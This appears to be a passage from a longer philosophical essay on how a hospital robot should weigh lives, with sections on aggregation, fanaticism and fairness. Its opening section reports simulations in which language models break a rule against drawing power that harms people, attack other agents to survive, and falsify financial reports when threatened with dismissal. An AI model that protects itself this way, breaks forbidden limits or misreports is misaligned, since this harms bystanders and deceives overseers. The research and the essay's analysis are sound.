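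### Language models that run short of energy

A robot might also leave a patient for a worse reason, to keep itself running. Several recent simulations test whether language models behave like this when they need energy to survive.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed four copies of the same model in a simulated environment for 13 turns. Each copy loses one unit of power per turn and drops out when it has none left. It can draw on a shared battery, transfer power to another copy or tap a grid that supplies ten units at a time. The copies are told in the prompt that the grid powers hospitals and homes and that using it is forbidden because it harms people. In the scarcest of the three settings, all four can survive if each takes 2.5 units from the shared battery. In the other two, they have enough power from the start.

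The 11 models differed widely in how often they tapped the grid. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B almost never did. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 31.3 times per run in the scarcest setting, or on about 60 per cent of the four copies' turns. Scarcity explained only part of this, because Qwen still tapped the grid 19.7 times per run in the setting with the most power, where none of the copies needed the energy. The models hardly ever transferred power to one another, even when sharing could have kept all of them running.

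Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two of the models that had broken the rule most often simulated feelings of guilt after each use of the grid and satisfaction after helping another copy. With this feedback, Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid on 15 per cent of turns in the scarcest setting, down from 69 per cent. Putting the same moral and emotional directions in the initial prompt worked much less well for Qwen, which tapped the grid 20.8 times per run, compared with 6.9 with the feedback. Some models with the longer prompt planned to break the rule first and make amends later. Prohibiting an action in a prompt evidently doesn't restrict a model the way removing the option would.

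Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used a grid world in which agents spend energy to move or stay still and die when they run out. The researchers gave the agents the rules but didn't tell them to survive. In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source. They could share energy, or one could kill the other and take its energy. In some trials, the researchers added a sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

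In a separate test, the agents were told to fetch treasure, but had to cross a poison zone that would kill them. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked, shared or followed the instruction to fetch the treasure.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the treasure instruction despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
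| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret these results as evidence of survival instincts that models acquire from human writing. That interpretation seems too strong, because five of the eight models never attacked and one added sentence cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, so GPT-4o may have attacked five times without the added sentence and once with it.

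Another problem with the treasure test is that agents may have turned back because they judged that dying on the way would accomplish nothing. Agents that obeyed in the poison test got less than half as far on average as most models did on the safe route, so many probably died before reaching the treasure. The danger was also poison, not a low battery, so the result is weak evidence of how agents manage scarce energy.

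Other experiments make survival an explicit goal or use a different threat. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents lose energy for every token, or piece of text, they generate, and larger models lose more. Their prompts make survival the primary motivation, and each day they can work for energy, donate some or remain idle. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), Lu, Fang and colleagues threatened a financial agent with dismissal if its company kept losing money. In the third year of losses, the four models they tested falsified the company's report in 40 to 80 per cent of runs.

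All these studies test whether models will protect themselves at the expense of other agents, people or an assigned task. None tests whether a model would recharge for the sake of later patients, because nobody in the simulations needs the agent to rescue them later. An onlooker who saw the robot in the recharge case drive away could not tell it from a selfish robot. Researchers could distinguish the two by varying how many later patients are likely. If no further emergencies are likely, a robot that recharges to help others should stay in R1, while a robot that protects itself would still leave.

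### Reserving capacity in advance

Emergency services mostly protect future patients before anyone has a claim on a particular ambulance. They decide how many ambulances to buy and where to put their bases, and some move free ambulances towards areas that have lost cover. Moving a free ambulance doesn't require anyone to turn away from a patient. Jagtenberg's thesis includes a method for making such moves that an ambulance service has used.

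A hospital could manage its robot in the same way. In Speith's version of the ward, tidying a room can use as much energy as a resuscitation. The hospital could tell the robot to refuse minor tasks that would leave it without enough power for one resuscitation and the trip back to its charging station. The robot would then face the situation Baum and colleagues describe only if an earlier emergency had used up the reserve. Patients might wait longer for minor help, such as a glass of water.

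On the day they arrive, the three patients in the worked example would all prefer this policy. If the robot always has enough power for the first emergency and time to recharge before each later one, a patient dies only when a resuscitation fails:

Risk of death (keep a reserve) = 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08

The corresponding risk was 0.38 under the rule of recharging first and 0.50 under the rule of treating the first patient, which left the robot stranded. The hospital can therefore get most of the benefit of looking ahead without abandoning anyone, as long as it plans before the battery runs low.

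The conflict can still return if a second emergency occurs before the robot has recharged. Professional codes would require a doctor in that position to stay with the patient, and under the Utrecht model a dispatcher would have to send the last free ambulance. Neither rule proves that staying is right, since institutions may adopt such rules to preserve trust, limit legal liability or prevent staff from acting on poor estimates. But a hospital that forbids its robot to leave would be following ordinary medical practice, and if it also keeps a reserve, it will seldom lose lives because of that rule.

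## What goes wrong when harms to different people are added up?

The recharge case weighs lives against lives, and few people deny that two lives can sometimes outweigh one. Critics of aggregation usually start with cases where one person faces a large loss and a great many others face tiny ones. If there are enough of the others, their losses add up to more than the one person's, so maximising utility means letting that person suffer the large loss, which can seem plainly wrong.

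### Jones and the World Cup

Scanlon described such a case in *What We Owe to Each Other*, the book that set out his contractualism. Electrical equipment at a television station has fallen on a man named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him very painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Waiting until the match ends would not make his injury worse, but he would be in pain for another hour.

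Scanlon gives no figures, but if the harms are added up, a large enough audience will always make waiting the better choice. If an hour of the shocks is as bad as ten million people each missing fifteen minutes of football, then by this reasoning the rescuers should wait whenever more than ten million are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once, however many viewers there are. No viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering, and on Scanlon's theory the viewers' smaller complaints cannot be added together to outweigh his.

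In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Bertram (2006) doubts that this verdict is as widely shared as Scanlon needs it to be. More usefully, one reader replied that rescuing Jones prevents a harm, whereas the viewers would only miss a benefit. Someone could therefore side with Jones because harms matter more than benefits, without rejecting aggregation.

### A life for headaches

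That explanation doesn't apply if the small losses are harms too. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) imagines a vast number of people whose minor headaches will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person, which would end the headaches immediately. If a headache scores −1 and a death −1,000,000, a million and one headaches are enough to justify the killing. Changing the scores changes only the number of headaches needed. Norcross defends the claim that some finite number would be enough, which he calls "life for headaches".

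His argument is a chain of comparisons. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but it would surely be better for one person to sprain an ankle than for billions to have mild headaches. Similarly, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, enough broken ankles are worse than one mutilation, and enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than one death. If each of the four steps takes a thousand of the lesser harm, "enough" is about a trillion headaches.

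Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a step or give up transitivity. If they reject the last step, which is the natural choice because death may seem different in kind from other harms, then one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, as Norcross points out. Calling a death and many headaches incomparable doesn't help either. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, then killing the innocent person is permissible. If an act must be at least as good as every alternative, then killing the person and sparing them are both forbidden.

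### Norcross's reply from speed limits

Norcross then argues that most people already accept something very similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives every year, while higher limits give drivers convenience. Yet few people think the government has a duty to impose the lower limit. Anyone who thinks it does would also have to consider whether it has a duty to lower the limit to 40 miles per hour, then to 30, and then to abolish private cars.

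He challenges his opponents to find a moral difference between the two trades, and rejects eight candidates.

| Proposed difference | Norcross's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell which road deaths the higher limit caused | A governor who kills the last survivors of a disaster with a hydrogen bomb acts no better than one who first records their names |
| There may be no fact about who would have lived | If someone unplugs a computer that was about to spare one of two prisoners at random, both die, and this is as bad as killing one known person |
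| Voters chose the system | Many victims are children, and only about 39 per cent of eligible voters took part in the 1994 congressional elections |
| The victims benefited from fast roads | Some never did, such as people who die from exhaust pollution |
| Road users accept the risk | Children have no say, and many adults have no other way to reach shops or doctors |
| The road deaths are only very likely | Giving the headache victim a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival would not make the killing seem acceptable |
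| Setting a speed limit lets people die but kills nobody | This is enough only if killing one person is worse than letting any number die |
| Nobody intends the road deaths | This is enough only if one intended death is worse than any number of foreseen ones |

To test the last two differences together, he describes a man carrying the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in the next town. The man is hurrying to catch his train there when he passes a drowning baby. If he stops, he will miss the train, and if he goes on, he neither kills the baby nor intends its death. Most people would still condemn him for going on, so their objection to trading a life for headaches cannot be only an objection to killing. The story closely resembles the recharge case, except that the people waiting for help have headaches instead of failing hearts.

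*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) instead uses small risks to argue that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since those risks would kill five people on average. It is also better for the five million to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day, as people seem to agree when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers.

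A follower of Frick's ex ante contractualism can deny the first premise, because nobody with a one-in-a-million risk has a complaint comparable to that of someone facing certain death. The argument from speed limits has a similar weakness. Before anyone knows who will crash, a higher limit may be in nearly every driver's interest. If a billion people with headaches each chose to take a pill that cures headaches and kills one user in a billion, few would object, although somebody would probably die. People seem to object to the original case because all the harm falls on one person who never had a fair chance of gaining from the arrangement. Real speed limits don't fully escape this objection, as Norcross's pollution victims show. His examples therefore refute the claim that convenience can never outweigh a life, but they leave open whether it matters how the risks are shared.

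### The surgeon and the five patients

In another well-known case, the losses are all the same size. A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man who has come in for a check-up is a suitable donor for all of them. In 1967, Philippa Foot raised the idea of killing someone for spare parts, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it into this case.

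If each transplant succeeds with probability 0.9 and a life is worth 100, killing the young man has an expected utility of 450, compared with 100 for sparing him. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must spare him, and most would say the same even if nobody could find out. They object that the surgeon would kill someone who was in no danger and use his body to save the others.

Neither objection applies to the robot. It doesn't cause the cardiac arrest in R1, and it gains nothing from the patient's death. Foot compared the surgeon with a doctor who must choose between using a scarce drug to save one patient or five, a choice Taurek later discussed. Unlike Taurek, she thought the doctor should save the five. She explained the difference between the surgeon and the doctor by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. The surgeon would break the stronger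 duty to fulfil the weaker one, whereas the doctor, like the robot, has to choose between people who all need help.

The ward case would be more like the surgeon's if the robot could recharge only by draining the battery of a ventilator that was keeping the patient in R1 alive. The robot would then kill the patient by recharging. Someone could consistently forbid this but allow the robot to leave a patient in cardiac arrest. Tomlin (2017) points out in *On Limited Aggregation* that a person can favour adding up claims when deciding whom to save and still deny that anyone may kill one person to save many.

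The transplant case is therefore evidence that maximising isn't a complete account of right action, but it doesn't show that adding up lives is a mistake when the choice is only about whom to save.

### Limited aggregation

Many philosophers want to reject trading a life for headaches while allowing that numbers sometimes matter. Scanlon suggested that a smaller harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater harm, and Frances Kamm has defended a similar idea. Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) turned this idea into a principle.

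On this principle, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain and the worse off they would be without help. The agent ignores any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it, then adds up the remaining claims, weighted by strength, and helps the group with the larger total. Enough people facing paraplegia can therefore outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches can.

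Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are too weak to count by asking when people may put themselves first. Suppose someone can either prevent a harm to themselves or save a stranger's life. Morality allows them to prevent their own paraplegia, so that claim is relevant to the stranger's, but it doesn't allow them to let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so that claim is irrelevant.

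In an online survey of 532 people, most of them philosophy students or members of a philosophers' mailing list, 63.9 per cent gave this combination of answers, saying that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31.2 per cent would always save the life, and only 4.1 per cent gave the utilitarian answer in both cases. Voorhoeve warns that the sample was unrepresentative, probably even of philosophers.

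He also cites a real case from 1990, when officials in Oregon were setting priorities for Medicaid, the public health programme for poor Americans. They recommended capping teeth ahead of treating life-threatening appendicitis because it was more cost-effective, and the public was outraged. The philosopher Daniel Hausman attributes the outrage to compassion rather than to a principle about relevant claims. He adds that every public health system treats minor ailments with money that could have saved lives. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes become serious, and that citizens may pay more for a system that also treats their colds, in which case treating colds takes nothing from dying patients.

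Critics also suspect that the idea of relevance has no basis beyond the verdicts it was designed to produce. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, tries to supply one by arguing that a morality concerned with individuals one at a time itself implies that the number of people matters in some conflicts but not in others. Mann (2026) defends limited aggregation in a doctoral thesis that starts from Voorhoeve's version.

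### What limited aggregation tells the robot

Limited aggregation would correct one fault in the robot's calculation. If a resuscitation is worth 100 and a glass of water is worth 1, a robot with a 0.9 chance of saving the patient in R1 would abandon that patient to deliver 91 glasses of water later in the week, even with no penalty for a flat battery. Limited aggregation rules this out because mild thirst isn't relevant to a death.

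But it doesn't protect the patient in R1 from the claims of people who may also die. If both later patients were certain to need resuscitation, two claims would compete with one of equal strength, and the robot should leave. Voorhoeve's 2015 article considers only choices whose outcomes are certain, so the principle has to be extended to cover the original case, in which each later emergency has a probability of 0.7. If we measure claims by what people would lose in an emergency, every claim concerns a whole life. If we measure them by prospects, each later patient has a claim to a 0.63 chance of rescue, and the present patient has a claim to a 0.9 chance. Few people would say that a person must give up a 0.63 chance of living so that a stranger can have a 0.9 chance. So the later claims are relevant on either measure, and together they amount to 1.26 expected rescues against 0.9.

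The verdict could be different in the earlier example of a hundred later patients, because each would gain only a 0.018 chance of rescue, which may be too small to count against a 0.9 chance. If so, the robot should stay, although leaving would save twice as many people on average. The philosopher Michael Otsuka holds that low risks don't count against serious harm that someone else is certain to suffer. Curran (2025) applies limits on aggregation to risks facing future people. According to a *Summary* of Emma Curran's earlier working paper, efforts to prevent distant catastrophes create only weak individual complaints, even if future lives matter as much as present ones, because it is so uncertain whom the efforts would help.

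### Choices that go round in a circle

Norcross's chain of comparisons is a problem for limited aggregation, because people who hold that view accept many of the small steps but reject the conclusion. Voorhoeve discusses an example with three groups: one person facing death, a thousand facing paraplegia and a billion who will each lose a finger. Suppose that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, that a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, and that a lost finger isn't relevant to a death. On this view, an agent choosing between two groups at a time should save the thousand over the one, the billion over the thousand and the one over the billion.

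When all three rescues are possible, the claims about fingers are disregarded, and the agent should save the thousand. If the dying person turns out to be beyond help, the agent should save the billion fingers instead. It may therefore be worth some effort to find out whether the dying person can be saved, even though the agent will let that person die either way.

Voorhoeve answers that ordinary morality has the same feature. Suppose you have a spare room. Taking in an asylum seeker would be generous, but you have no duty to do it. Then an acquaintance you once promised to put up asks to stay. You may no longer keep the room empty just for your own comfort, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead. The acquaintance's request changes what you may do, even if you were never going to say yes to him.

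Tomlin finds such replies convincing when the question is what someone ought to choose. They are less helpful to philosophers such as Larry Temkin, who apply limited aggregation to which outcomes are better. If a death is worse than any number of headaches despite the chain of small steps, the outcomes form a circle in which each is better than the next. Norcross imagines a driver who must send a runaway trolley towards one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If each result is worse than one of the others, whatever the driver does is wrong.

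The circle is a practical problem for a machine that maximises expected utility, because no designer can reproduce these choices by giving each outcome a fixed score. The first score would have to be larger than the second, the second larger than the third, and the third larger than the first. To reproduce the choices, the score for saving the thousand would have to depend on who else could have been saved.

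Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths, as patients on any real ward do. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment just outweigh one person facing death, and mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. Now suppose ten people facing mild impairment join each side. If the agent compares each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, the ten who join the dying person count, because they compete with people facing severe impairment, but the ten who join the larger group don't, because they compete with someone facing death. Adding the same claims to both sides can therefore reverse the decision. Comparing every claim with the strongest claim overall avoids this result, but Tomlin argues that it leads to others just as hard to accept.

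### Small risks repeated many times

In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) argues that limited aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts when harms are uncertain and an agent makes many decisions. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu reconstructs the argument using three cases. The version here uses a billion where Wu uses a "zillion".

In one case, you can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, but snapping creates a one-in-a-billion chance that someone else will die. You should snap, since people rightly take greater risks when they drive to buy someone an aspirin. In another case, a single snap cures a billion headaches but is certain to kill one random member of another group of a billion people. A supporter of limited aggregation says you must not snap.

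The third case connects them. You walk down a corridor with a billion rooms on each side. At each pair of rooms, you can press a button that cures a headache on the left and gives the person on the right one of a billion tickets in a lottery whose winner dies. Each press has the same effect as the harmless-looking snap, so it should be permissible. But if you press every button, you cure a billion headaches and one person certainly dies, which is the result you were forbidden to cause with a single snap.

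Wu replies that risk isn't the source of the problem, because the same conflict arises when every outcome is certain. Suppose that limited aggregation favours saving twenty arms over one life, twenty fingers over one arm, and one life over any number of fingers. An agent then has three choices to make, on three different days:

| Day | Options | Choice under limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
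| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday the agent has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each.

Wu concludes that supporters of limited aggregation must accept that a series of permissible choices can be impermissible as a whole, and argues that everyone has reason to accept this. Suppose you like tea and coffee in different ways and have no preference between them, even if one comes with an extra dollar. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee with a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee over tea with a dollar. Each choice is reasonable, but you end up with one tea and one coffee when you could have had both drinks and two dollars. Moral choices can work the same way. You may be required to endure one more second of pain to spare a hundred people an hour of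 it, but you aren't required to keep doing so until the seconds add up to decades.

Horton raised a related dilemma in 2018. Hart (2025) describes its two horns in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*. On the first, a losing group can become the winner after both groups gain claims, even though the original winner gained more and stronger ones. On the second, two groups that each win separately can lose when they are combined, much as in Wu's table. Hart denies that the dilemma is fatal.

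These replies help a person who makes decisions one at a time more than they help a robot's designers. Suppose that each time the robot takes someone a painkiller for a headache, it uses power, which adds a one-in-100,000 chance that a later patient will die for lack of help. Any single errand seems acceptable, but 100,000 of them will lead to one death on average. A designer who writes a policy for the robot decides about all the errands together, and so cannot defend the policy by saying that each errand was permissible when the robot set out. If no number of headaches can outweigh a death, the hospital should apparently stop the robot from carrying painkillers.

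The designer could avoid that result by measuring each person's claim by their prospects, since a one-in-100,000 risk of death may well give someone a weaker claim than a headache does. But a one-in-a-billion risk gives a weaker claim still, so this measure would also permit the single snap that is certain to kill somebody. It would forbid the snap only if people could tell beforehand who was going to die.

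## What goes wrong when chances are averaged?

Maximising expected utility can also lead to troubling choices when nobody objects to adding up lives. A very unlikely outcome can decide the choice if it is valuable enough. How chances are divided between people also makes no difference to expected utility, even when two people have an equal claim to something only one can have.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

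Suppose a robot can give a treatment that has a 0.9 chance of saving one person. With the same power it could run an experiment that has a one in a trillion chance of saving a thousand trillion people, most of them not yet born. If each life is worth 1, the expected utilities are:

EU(treat) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

EU(experiment) = 1/10¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000

The experiment scores over a thousand times higher, although it will almost certainly save nobody. A robot that repeated it every second would wait nearly 32,000 years on average for one success. A lower probability gives the same result if the number of people who would be saved rises in proportion. For example, a one in a trillion trillion chance of saving 10²⁷ people also has an expected value of 1,000 lives.

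Fanaticism, as philosophers use the term, is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any guaranteed modest gain. Anyone who maximises expected utility and sets no upper limit on utility is committed to this view.

The victim in *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a version of Blaise Pascal, the philosopher who argued that even a small chance of eternal life outweighs any earthly reward. Bostrom's Pascal maximises expected utility and counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back many times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay.

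The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and would use them to keep any promise however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return:

EU(hand over the wallet) = 1/10¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

Pascal can't find a mistake in this and hands over the wallet. All the happy days would be his own, so the problem doesn't come from adding up benefits to different people.

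Pascal probably gave in to the mugger too early. In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) takes up Pascal's first answer, that a larger promise is less credible. If a promise ten times as large is less than a tenth as likely to be kept, its expected value is lower. Pascal lost this defence when he assigned the same probability to every promise the mugger might make.

But this defence works only against people who make promises. The experiment's chance of success depends on how the world works and need not fall in proportion as the number of people who would benefit grows. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub, where a stranger asks for a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it, not on magic.

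### The devil's deals

Refusing all such gambles is difficult. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on.

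Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 693 exchanges, you are more likely than not to get nothing. After 50,000, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must do at least one of three things:

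- Timidity: at some point it permits you to turn down any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
- Recklessness: it recommends giving up any certain gain for a tiny chance of a large enough one. This is very nearly what others call fanaticism.
- Non-transitivity: it breaks the transitivity axiom.

The argument has the same structure as Norcross's chain from headaches to a death, with falling probabilities in place of increasingly serious harms. It may be harder to resist, because someone can claim that death differs in kind from a broken leg, but there is no natural boundary between high and low probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas find all three results hard to accept. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but admit that their paradox could reasonably make someone more willing to.

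### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that we should accept recklessness because the alternatives are worse. He admits his own intuition is against it, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. He assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it, with no upper limit, but he does not assume that we should maximise expected value.

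Wilkinson begins with a chain of gambles like the devil's. Saving ten billion people with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one person for certain, and saving vastly more people with a slightly lower probability seems better still. After about 28 million steps, the probability is below one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the certain rescue. Wilkinson concedes that an opponent might reject one of the steps, so he adds two more arguments.

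An opponent might hold that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a gain, however large, is never better than saving a thousand people for certain. We can then ask whether they think the same about saving one person for certain.

Wilkinson's opponent may say that a one in a trillion chance of saving enough people is better than the other option. But if we multiply the number of people in both options by a thousand, they have to reverse the ranking, although the probabilities and proportions are unchanged. Wilkinson finds this reversal unreasonable if every life is worth the same.

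Alternatively, they may say that no gain at those odds is better than any certain gain, however small. We can then list probabilities from one in a trillion up to 1, as close together as we like. Somewhere on the list there must be two neighbours such that no gain at the lower probability is better than any gain at the higher one. Otherwise, a chain of improvements would connect the two ends. So opponents could not rank saving a galaxy at the lower probability above curing one headache at the higher, even though the two probabilities might differ by only a trillionth of a per cent.

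His last argument concerns events nobody can change. The total value of the world includes the lives of people in ancient Egypt, and we don't know exactly how well those lives went. For any target total, saving one person for certain makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if everything else falls short by the value of one life or less. The gamble makes the difference whenever it succeeds and everything else falls short by no more than the value of the prize.

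If our uncertainty about everything else covers a wide enough range, the gamble gives at least as good a chance as the certain rescue of reaching any given target, and a better chance of reaching some. Almost everyone agrees that such an option is better. The opponent, who must prefer the certain rescue when the past is known, may therefore have to prefer the gamble when it is unknown.

Wilkinson thinks a further consequence is even worse. The opponent could spend years studying the Indus Valley civilisation, about which we know less than about Egypt. They know beforehand that, whatever they discover, they will conclude that the gamble is no better than the rescue. Yet until they do the research, they have to say that the gamble is better.

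How much this matters depends on how uncertain we are. When the choice is between a one in a trillion gamble and one certain rescue, the condition Wilkinson cites requires uncertainty on a scale of about a trillion lives. Historians are less uncertain than that about Bronze Age Egypt or India. Wilkinson accepts that we may know enough about Egypt to avoid the problem there, but relies instead on our ignorance of how many planets are inhabited. The argument is therefore strongest for someone who counts distant galaxies in the total and has no idea what they contain.

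### The price of accepting fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism has a problem too. They adapt the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a ½ chance of 2 units of value, a ¼ chance of 4, an ⅛ chance of 8 and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expectation, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Whatever prize you won, you would want to exchange it for a new ticket, so the ticket is better than every prize it could give you. Beckstead and Thomas prove that, even without using expected utility, a fanatic must rank some gamble above every prize it could give if they accept the very plausible principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

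Fanatics are also likely to become obsessed with infinite gains. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite gain is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite gain should be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is almost sure no infinite gain is possible. It can use its resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for an infinite gain. Fanatics would keep looking, perhaps for ever.

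Even believing that fanaticism is false may not help. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem with moral theories in place of people. Under the theorem's conditions, your utility function is a weighted sum of the utility functions of all the theories you think might be true. If one of those theories sets no limit on utility, the sum has no limit either, however little you believe in that theory. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this could instead be an objection to using expected utility to handle moral doubt.

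*Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that always refusing such gambles conflicts with three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be made better or worse. But it finds that the positive case for even a weak form of fanaticism needs more controversial premises. As a compromise, it suggests that people who dislike fanaticism could decline to rank the gamble and the certain gain, although a robot would still have to choose between them.

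### Putting a limit on utility

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism and still maximise expected utility is to bound the utility function, so that no outcome can score above some maximum. For example, a designer could score saving *N* people as

U(*N*) = *N* / (*N* + 1,000,000)

This function never reaches 1. Saving one person scores about 0.000001, saving a million scores 0.5, and saving a billion scores 0.999. The treatment, with a 0.9 chance of saving one person, now has an expected utility of about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The experiment's expected utility is only about 10⁻¹², because even saving a thousand trillion lives scores less than 1. The robot therefore gives the treatment.

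The drawback appears when the numbers of people are large and the probabilities are ordinary. Saving a billion people for certain scores 0.999001, while a 0.999 chance of saving a trillion scores 0.998999. The robot would therefore give up a near-certain chance of saving a thousand times as many people to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a starker case in which your future depends on a coin toss. On heads you get 10¹⁰ happy years, and on tails an hour of misery. You could instead have 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and one more second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the maximum, maximising expected utility means refusing the swap, because the extra years add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away.

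If the limit applies to the whole world, distant events also matter more than they should, because the value of a rescue depends on how well everything else is going. With the designer's function, someone who learned that a billion people had been saved in another galaxy would have to treat one more rescue as worth about a millionth of what it was worth before. Beckstead and Thomas point out that knowing great things happened long ago in remote galaxies could hardly make it trivial to help hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty.

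A bound on utility doesn't prevent every odd preference for long shots, either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the records are true, the world is so close to maximum utility that a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. An option that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, might therefore have higher expected utility.

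A limit on how bad things can get is also hard to accept, because once a disaster had killed enough people, avoiding further deaths would hardly matter.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another proposal keeps utilities unchanged but treats very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and several philosophers have defended versions of it. It gives the right answer in the case of Pascal's mugger, but what it recommends depends on how finely we describe the outcomes.

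Suppose a rescue robot serves a city of 100,000 people, each of whom has an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of falling ill and needing it tonight. The expected number of emergencies is two, and the chance of at least one is about 0.86. Suppose also that the robot lists a separate outcome for each set of people who might fall ill, and ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000. Every outcome in which someone falls ill is below that threshold, while the outcome in which nobody does has a probability of about 0.14. The robot will therefore plan for a night without emergencies.

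Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by ranking a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and giving almost no weight to the extremes at either end. The robot would then consider how many emergencies there might be rather than who has them. But the repaired rule still has a threshold, near which the size of the gain hardly matters. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability slightly below the threshold would be no better than creating one with a probability slightly above it. And if the rule ignores a chance of 0.00001, it still recommends giving up any certain gain for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one, which is hardly less fanatical.

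### Tossing a coin for a kidney

A preference for fairness can conflict with expected utility even when every probability is moderate. Two patients, A and B, will die without a transplant, but there is only one kidney. They have equally strong claims to it and would benefit equally. The hospital can give the kidney to A or toss a coin. Diamond (1967) used a case of this kind against Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*.

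If a successful transplant is worth 100 whoever receives it, the calculation is:

EU(give it to A) = 100

EU(toss) = ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100

Many people nevertheless prefer the toss, because it gives B a chance. No way of scoring who receives the kidney can make the toss better than both giving it to A and giving it to B. If the transplant is worth *x* when A gets it and *y* when B does, the toss is worth (*x* + *y*)/2, which can't be more than both *x* and *y*. Bounding the utilities makes no difference, since exactly one person is saved in every outcome.

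Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace this result to the principle that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the coin lands. On heads, A gets the kidney under both options. On tails, B gets it if the hospital tosses and A gets it if the hospital doesn't, but these outcomes are equally good. Anyone who prefers the toss must reject the principle or deny that the outcomes are equally good.

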